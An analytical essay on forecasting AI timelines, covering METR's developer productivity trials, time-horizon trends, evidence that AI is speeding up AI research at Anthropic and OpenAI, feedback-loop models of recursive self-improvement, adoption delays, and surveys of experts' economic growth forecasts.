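The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October are the closest match to the survey's milestone, but fewer than half of the main results came with proofs that a computer can check. Even for those, somebody must confirm that the formal statement is the theorem mathematicians care about, and the rest depend on human review. The model also worked on problems that people had already posed, so the release doesn't show that the model can choose its own theorems. It failed on thousands of other problems, so it is doubtful that it succeeds "routinely," as the milestone requires. Nobody has shown that the milestone as written has been met, but few people would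 still forecast it for 2045.

The 2023 respondents expected AI to take even longer, 27 years, to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result survives review and the model needed no such help, AI will have done this before the supposedly easier task. This is possible because a system can solve one famous problem without being able to produce good mathematics on demand.

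For machine learning itself, respondents expected that in 19 years a system could take a one-sentence question, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, one of the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveys. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

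Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. Authors may also be harder to satisfy than a conference's reviewers, especially when an agent has approached the question differently from them. Still, the result suggests that agents could do the engineering well before they could exercise the judgement that a publishable study requires. Researchers who treated their own job as a single task in their forecasts missed that difference, which matters for anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research.

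### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge whether AI helps them even when they use it in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on the subject, a randomized trial by METR, the organization that measures time horizons. The developers thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down.

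METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-established software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, most of which were expected to take no more than a few hours. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

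Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still thought AI had reduced it by 20%. In the recordings, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

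METR had also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists expected AI to save 39% of the time, and machine-learning experts expected 38%. Knowing how the models worked did not help the machine-learning experts predict how AI would affect experienced programmers, and both groups were further off than the developers themselves.

The trial was small, and its setting was unusually hard for AI. The developers knew their code so well that a model could add little, and their projects had high, often unwritten standards for documentation and style. More than half had not used Cursor before. AI might well have saved time for a beginner or someone starting a new project. But these limits affect the estimate of how much AI slows people down more than the evidence that people misjudge the effect, since the developers were estimating their own work, on their own projects, right after doing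 it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published in February 2026, METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and by 4% for the newcomers. Both intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for newcomers.

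METR thought these estimates were probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, which are probably the tasks where AI saves the most time. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025, but that its experiment could no longer reliably measure by how much. The 2025 slowdown therefore doesn't describe current tools well. There is less reason to doubt the warning about people's impressions, because the follow-up did not show that developers had learned to judge their own speed.

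Even a correct impression of one's own speed can mislead people about final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how software production changes after developers adopt AI. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that coding activity rose by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

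People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, and having more programs to choose from doesn't give users more time to use them. Download counts miss some benefits, such as small programs people write for their own use. But a programmer who produces nearly three times as much code may feel that software has been transformed when most users haven't noticed a change.

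### From daily work to timelines

Andrej Karpathy has drawn on his experience as a founding member of OpenAI and as leader of the computer vision team for Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *AGI is still a decade away*, he explained why it takes so long to turn a demonstration into a product. He said that a system that works 90% of the time is good enough for a demonstration, but that each extra nine of reliability, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years there.

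The extra nines matter because long jobs have many steps. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets 90% of steps right will finish about 12% of jobs. At 99% it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. At Tesla's pace, four more nines would take between seven and ten years, though Karpathy did not calculate his decade this way. He described it as an intuition from about fifteen years of watching how predictions in the field turned out.

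The comparison with cars is weakest where an agent can catch its own mistakes, because a program can fail a test ten times without hurting anyone and then pass. Karpathy replied that serious software is more like driving than it seems, because one security flaw can expose millions of people's private data. His argument is persuasive for banks and hospitals, but less so for research code that runs only inside an AI company.

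In the same interview, he said that coding agents had been little help with his latest project because they kept misunderstanding its unusual code. A few months later, in January 2026, he wrote that he had gone from about 80% manual coding and autocompletion in November to about 80% agents in December, and called this the biggest change to how he programmed in roughly two decades. In February he wrote that coding agents had basically only started working in December.

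The argument about nines could still hold, since an agent can become very useful long before anyone can let it work unsupervised on a bank's software. But his October opinion of agents was out of date by the new year. Experience with current tools is valuable only until the tools change, and at that time they were changing every few months.

Patel based his own forecast on how little language models learn from use. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he reported spending over a hundred hours trying to get them to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks. A human assistant might start out no better but would improve by learning his preferences and noticing what had gone wrong, whereas a model starts each session much as it started the last. He compared this with teaching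 the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next.

He concluded that, even if progress stopped, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a person. His experience is more useful than a general impression of speed because it pointed to a specific missing ability, and other people can check whether developers have supplied it. But a user can know that an ability is missing without knowing how long researchers will take to add it, so the dates depend on something he couldn't learn from his hundred hours of experience.

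How much the lack of a useful assistant should affect a forecast also depends on the order in which the forecaster expects abilities to arrive. Someone who thought AI would reliably book meetings and do the shopping years before it could do research had reason to expect a longer wait when such assistants were still missing in 2024. But a forecaster who expected AI companies to automate their own research first had little reason to change their forecast.

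Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in September 2025 that tools that work well could mislead staff at AI companies. He guessed that agents that succeed half the time at engineering tasks that take a person eight hours might double the productivity of a company's engineers, but would speed up overall AI progress by only about 15–20%. Even a fourfold gain in engineering productivity would, on fairly generous assumptions, speed up overall progress by only 50%.

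The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of AI research, and experiments also need computing power. Progress also comes from larger training runs and more data. Greenblatt estimated that research on algorithms and software supplies about 55% of progress. If the other 45% continued at its old speed, that research would need to run about 1.36 times as fast to make overall progress 1.2 times as fast, since 0.55 × 1.36 + 0.45 ≈ 1.2. At that rate, the company would make a year's progress in ten months. Those two saved months would be hard to notice, even though an engineer working twice as fast would notice the difference every day.

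He therefore expected a period, probably longer than a year, in which agents greatly change engineering and some staff repeatedly announce that full automation is months away. He expected some skeptics to make the opposite mistake and declare that the intelligence explosion had already happened and proved harmless. He did not think that false alarms would make it safe to ignore the next one, because a sudden advance might be very hard to rule out at that stage.

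Greenblatt says his numbers are guesses, and they could be too low. Besides finishing the same experiments sooner, faster engineers can make experiments more efficient to run and attempt projects that used to be impractical. He gave a 15% chance that agents at this level would more than double the speed of AI progress, partly because they might contribute in other ways, such as producing better training data.

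### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Access to unreleased models should help AI companies' employees predict the next few months. But many of them work on chips, data or sales, and a customer who runs agents all day may know more about what agents can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that even people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

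People who work in AI can also wrongly assume that other workplaces are like their own. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. It had hardly come true for programmers in general. Even where AI did write 90% of the code, that figure did not measure its share of the engineers' work, since they still had to specify and check the code.

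Insiders also have a financial reason to expect fast progress. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, which are worth more if investors believe that the technology will soon transform the economy. Executives have to raise billions of dollars on that belief. This can bias forecasts without anyone lying, because people are quicker to accept an argument that makes their work important and their shares valuable. A company may also have a reason to play down fast progress, for instance if it fears that alarming forecasts will lead to regulation. Critics have interests too, such as a rival research programme to fund or a reputation for skepticism to protect.

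Selection could produce short timelines among AI company staff even if nobody's judgement were biased. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers expect HLMI within ten years, and that they are four times as likely as the others to join a leading AI company. Half of the company's researchers will then arrive expecting HLMI within ten years, before seeing any unreleased models. In a survey of the company's staff, their forecasts would count as agreement among insiders, although inside access had contributed nothing to them. Later departures might widen the gap between the company and the field if people who come to doubt that HLMI is near find the work less exciting and leave.

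Surveys of conference authors probably have the opposite problem, because they under-represent staff at the leading companies. AI Impacts' surveys may therefore give later dates than a survey of everyone who works in AI would, and they miss much of what people inside the companies know. Including more insiders would add their knowledge but also the influence of their incentives, and a survey that asks only for dates can't separate the two.

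Scored forecasts could separate them, but the best-informed people may be unable to take part. In a comment on Steinhardt's article, one participant in the 2022 tournament said he had recused himself from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Another reader replied that prediction markets should welcome such information, and others objected that an employee or tester who has promised secrecy can't reveal it through a forecast. If other insiders also stayed out, the tournament's scores understate how well AI experts can forecast a few months ahead.

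## Does fast progress imply early transformation?

Some people who expect AI to transform society soon have inside information. Most rely on an argument that anyone can check, which has five premises:

1. AI systems are solving problems quickly.
2. The pace will hold or rise.
3. The remaining problems are of the same kind as the ones AI has already solved.
4. Companies will soon turn the solutions into products.
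5. People and firms will soon make wide use of the products.

If a forecaster gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The conclusion may be somewhat more likely than that, because it could be true even if a premise were false. For example, progress might slow down and still reach its goal only five years later. But someone who has evidence only that AI is solving problems quickly still has to defend the other four premises.

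### How soon could AI do a month's work?

The evidence for fast progress is strong, even allowing for faulty tests and leaked answers, but beating a series of benchmarks may not bring AI much closer to transforming the world. Time horizons, which rate tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, are easier to turn into a forecast date. METR tests an AI system on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

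That horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months, and the long-run average from 2019 to 2025 was about 207 days. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.8 more times (log₂(167/12)) before a system can do half of all month-long tasks.

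| Doubling time | Months from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 26 | April 2028 |

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it reported the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, only as "at least 16 hours". A correction in March 2026 had also cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but that matters little here because it is only about a third of a doubling. The larger concerns are that 167 hours is ten times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably, and that METR's tasks are unusually well defined.

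Stefan Schubert argues that trends like this one have changed what a cautious person should believe. In 2020 the best-known timeline forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, compared the computing power needed to train AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. Its median date was around 2052, but using a different biological comparison could move the date by decades, so people who distrusted long chains of theory had reason to ignore it. Schubert thinks that now that AI's measured abilities and revenue are growing fast, anyone who expects a long wait has to explain why the trends will break. He accepts that technical obstacles or governments might break them.

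His critics answer that extrapolating a trend is not evidence unless you know what is causing it. They are right that a trend alone doesn't justify expecting it to continue, but a forecast that it will slow needs a cause too. The most obvious one is that developers will run short of a resource they need.

### Slowing inputs

AI companies have made much of their progress by using more computing power, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues that they can't keep increasing it as cheaply. If a company spends $100 million on a model's initial training and $1 million on reinforcement learning, raising the reinforcement learning budget to $10 million adds only 9% to the total cost. Once the company spends $100 million on each, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Of the 25 researchers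 Field and colleagues interviewed, 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third each year. At the lower growth figure, the two together make training about 12 times as effective each year (4 × 3). If growth in computing power fell to twofold a year, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year to maintain that pace, which is about 1.6 times their present rate on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 ÷ ln 3). Ord's argument is much weaker if AI can speed up the search for better algorithms by that much.

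### AI that speeds up AI research

In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* cited the short gap between two releases of OpenAI's coding model as a sign that AI was starting to improve itself. The gap was under two months, when six months or a year had been common. But companies choose their release dates, so their internal measurements are more useful.

*RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent appeared. Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.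 Both figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI finds agents worth paying for, but it doesn't measure research output.

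METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's help alone was making progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

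Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tasks also had clear answers, so harder-to-judge work may not have sped up as much. Outsiders can't settle these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

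Anthropic staff who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so most of the individual gain did not carry through to faster model improvement. Still, the measured twofold speed-up was higher than many people expected. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

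### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

If AI doubles the pace of research once, timelines shorten by a limited amount, but they shorten far more if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists modelled this feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. They asked under what conditions the loop could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in staff or computing power.

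The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Each pass through the loop produces a bigger improvement than the last if the product is above 1, and a smaller one if it is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capabilities to better algorithms at about 6.5, on a scale tied to the ECI. The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, so each extra ECI point must make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%, more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own gains that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives a loop strength of 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6, which is below the threshold, though they think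 it has been rising.

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still matter a great deal. At a strength of 0.6, an improvement of one unit leads to a further 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units. If the strength stayed constant, AI would eventually multiply the effect of people's own research by about 2.5 without causing runaway growth.

The same month, the futurist Ramez Naam made a more skeptical estimate in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculating that the loop would need to be 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. If he means the same thing by strength, his figure is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the multiplier is at most 1.25. METR's November estimate fits the economists' figure better than Naam's and weakens one of his arguments, summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, that there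 was no sign yet of faster progress. However, the economists' 9% comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, which METR's experiment with developers found unreliable. If the true gain were half as large, the strength would be about 0.3 and the multiplier about 1.4.

The loop could also weaken as it runs. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI agents can improve only one of them. Even making that process free would just halve the cost of training, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some algorithms are also already near their limits. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out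 a long, rapid acceleration.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project combines several of these trends in one model. Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for an Automated Coder. The group came to see problems with this method because nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any is, and because people disagree about how much the trend will speed up.

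In mid-2026 the group added two other methods. One uses coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model is based on the excess over 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift had reached 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

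The result depends little on the present uplift. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 to be roughly the lowest plausible value. From there, the excess over 1 must double 8.9 times, which takes 44 months, so even a large disagreement about today's tools moves the date by less than two years. The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it is poor. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo used a slower figure, partly because the newest model was ahead of the long-term trend and partly because colleagues he respected thought the doubling time was longer.

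The other new method uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold at the leading companies for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extends that relationship and guesses how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, although he had chosen the numbers separately. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose all the numbers himself and all three methods extend the same few years of growth. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% in his own forecast.

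The group's dates moved only slightly earlier in that update, then much earlier in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. According to a quote in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters also gave 35–65% chances that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of progress speeding up as much as it did at about 4%.

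A three-year change after one report could be reasonable, even though it looks excessive and thezvi complains that the companies had been saying much the same for months. Someone who had discounted the companies' claims as self-interested could learn a lot from outside researchers who confirmed them. In a model where progress feeds on itself, a modest change in the current speed also moves the later milestones a long way. A more serious problem is that the report's key evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it justified so large an update. The new dates also reflect what is technically possible if nobody deliberately slows development, so a reader who expects companies or governments to hold AI back has reason to expect later dates.

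### Are the remaining problems of the same kind?

The last failures may take the longest to remove, as Karpathy found with self-driving cars. Time horizons give a rough estimate of how this could affect AI agents. Ord has suggested that an agent might have the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If so, its chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon, the task length in hours at which it succeeds half the time.

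With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, such an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.9 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of up to ten minutes. To complete month-long tasks with 99% reliability, it would need a 50% horizon of 69 working months. That requires 6.1 more doublings than completing half of those tasks. The extra doublings would take two years if the horizon doubled every four months, or three and a half years if it doubled every 207 days.

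Gus Hamilton found that a different curve may fit METR's data equally well. In it, the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, so a larger share of failures come early. This curve predicts more success on very long tasks, but the same agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of between about half a minute and seven minutes. If the trend continued, requiring higher reliability would still delay the date by years, not decades.

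The calculation assumes that whatever fixed the earlier failures will also fix the last ones, which skeptics dispute. Fifteen of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that telling good ideas from bad would be harder than producing them. One doctoral student argued that models learn what is typical in their data, but the most valuable ideas are exceptional.

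*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because several prominent researchers had said that agents were finding only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a late record, an amount that would pay for roughly a 4% gain by people. The Decoder reports that the agents had made only small contributions so far.

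Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 doubted that AGI was close, now thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to a claimed solution of a famous open problem in about three years. He argues that in both fields, a system that can run continuously can find many easy gains that people never had time to pursue. The comparison is fair for improvements that a computer can check quickly, but less convincing for new model designs that can only be tested with an expensive training run.

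AI research could therefore accelerate while most other work does not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from broad ones that affect economic output. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might become extremely good at work that can be clearly scored, including much of mathematics and programming, but still lack the data to improve at managing a school. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly says it is unclear which tasks models will master next outside code and command-line work.

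### From a capable model to wide use

The premises about products and use add further delays. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, firms want 80% reliability, and the developer tests the model for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If the product then spreads at the average rate in older diffusion studies, half of its eventual adopters will have it after about six and a half years.

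| Step | Time added | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do half of month-long tasks | | May 2027 |
| A model can do 80% of them | 6.5 months | November 2027 |
| The developer releases it | 6 months | May 2028 |
| Half of eventual adopters use it | 6.5 years | late 2034 |

Adoption takes nearly three times as long as everything before it. Forecasters disagree about whether horizons double every 89 days or every 207, but that choice moves the date for 80% reliability by only 21 months. Requiring 99% reliability would add another year and a half. A better estimate of how long adoption takes would therefore improve a forecast of transformative change more than a better estimate of the pace of research.

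The delay in the table may well be too long, because AI companies can add a new model to services people already use. If that cut the last step to one year, half of adopters would be using the model by mid-2029. But the table may also leave out a later delay, because on the "normal technology" view a firm that has the model must still reorganise its work before much changes.

A developer's staff can use its AI systems before they are released as products, so the premise that progress will speed up is partly independent of the premises about customers. But changes within a research company, even large ones, don't by themselves transform anything outside it.

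### What revenue can show

People most clearly treat deployment as evidence for timelines when they cite revenue. Rapidly rising sales are good evidence that some customers find AI useful, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. Sales are also better evidence of this than a count of weekly users.

According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. Todd asks whether this reflected growth in AI as a whole or customers moving from one company to another. If a market grows from $100 million to $150 million while one firm's sales grow from $10 million to $60 million, the firm has grown sixfold but the market has grown by only 50%. Todd therefore proposes watching what happens once Anthropic has most of the industry's revenue and little left to take from OpenAI.

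Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to about $30 billion in the spring of 2026, or roughly 6.7-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would exceed the world's current annual output, about $111 trillion, in a little over four years. Either the growth will slow or the world economy will change radically, and past revenue growth isn't enough to determine which.

People who use revenue as evidence don't need the trend to last that long. If revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would reach $3 trillion in less than two and a half years, and a company with sales that large would probably be doing a substantial part of the world's office work. For timelines to be long, growth would have to slow sharply and soon. It is fair to ask skeptics why that would happen, but the question isn't very hard to answer, because companies' growth usually slows as they get bigger.

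Revenue is also a doubtful measure of AI's abilities. Sales can rise because a company has opened a data centre and can serve more customers, or because it has one excellent product for programmers. They can understate progress when prices fall, or when people get far more value from a chatbot than they pay for it. Spending doesn't prove that customers benefited either, as the flat profit figures in McKinsey's survey suggest. Revenue may matter more as funding than as evidence of progress, since sales of even a narrow coding tool can pay for research on general AI.

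### What experts expect if AI speeds up

A forecaster can accept that AI will accelerate AI research without expecting large consequences. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot study to find out where people disagree. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in effective compute, which accounts for both larger training runs and better algorithms.

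The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, but the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. Superhuman scores on day-long research tasks would have had little effect on either group's forecasts, because many forecasters already expected such scores by 2027. So even if an AI system reaches a month-long horizon on schedule, these forecasters would still consider a threefold acceleration unlikely. METR's later figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is also below three, but it uses a different measure.

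The groups differed far more about what acceleration would do to society. METR asked about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in one year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when participants supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. Experts tended to assume that such progress meant AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. The medians are uncertain because there were only 18 participants, but such a wide gap is unlikely to be due only to who happened to take part.

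A larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern for economic growth. It questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast American growth both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI can do years of research in months or days, outperform all freelance software engineers, and control robots that help in any home or factory, and it is as cheap and reliable as people.

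| Median forecast of yearly growth | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the economy would double in 20 years instead of 28 at their median forecast growth rate for the late 2040s, and in about 13 years at the AI experts' median rate. Those are large changes, but even the AI experts' median is far below the growth people usually have in mind when they call AI transformative.

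One extra percentage point of growth is a strangely low forecast for an economy in which machines can do almost any job as cheaply as a person. Schubert suspects that respondents didn't fully take in the scenario and had thought little about such an economy. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, so they weren't simply rushing. The instructions also included a reminder that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay adoption, and many economists cited slow adoption as a reason for expecting modest growth.

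Karger and colleagues then worked out how much of the disagreement about long-run growth came from each source. Experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist, so even a perfect forecast of research progress would leave most of their disagreement unresolved. This is evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that people differ mainly about how capable AI will become.
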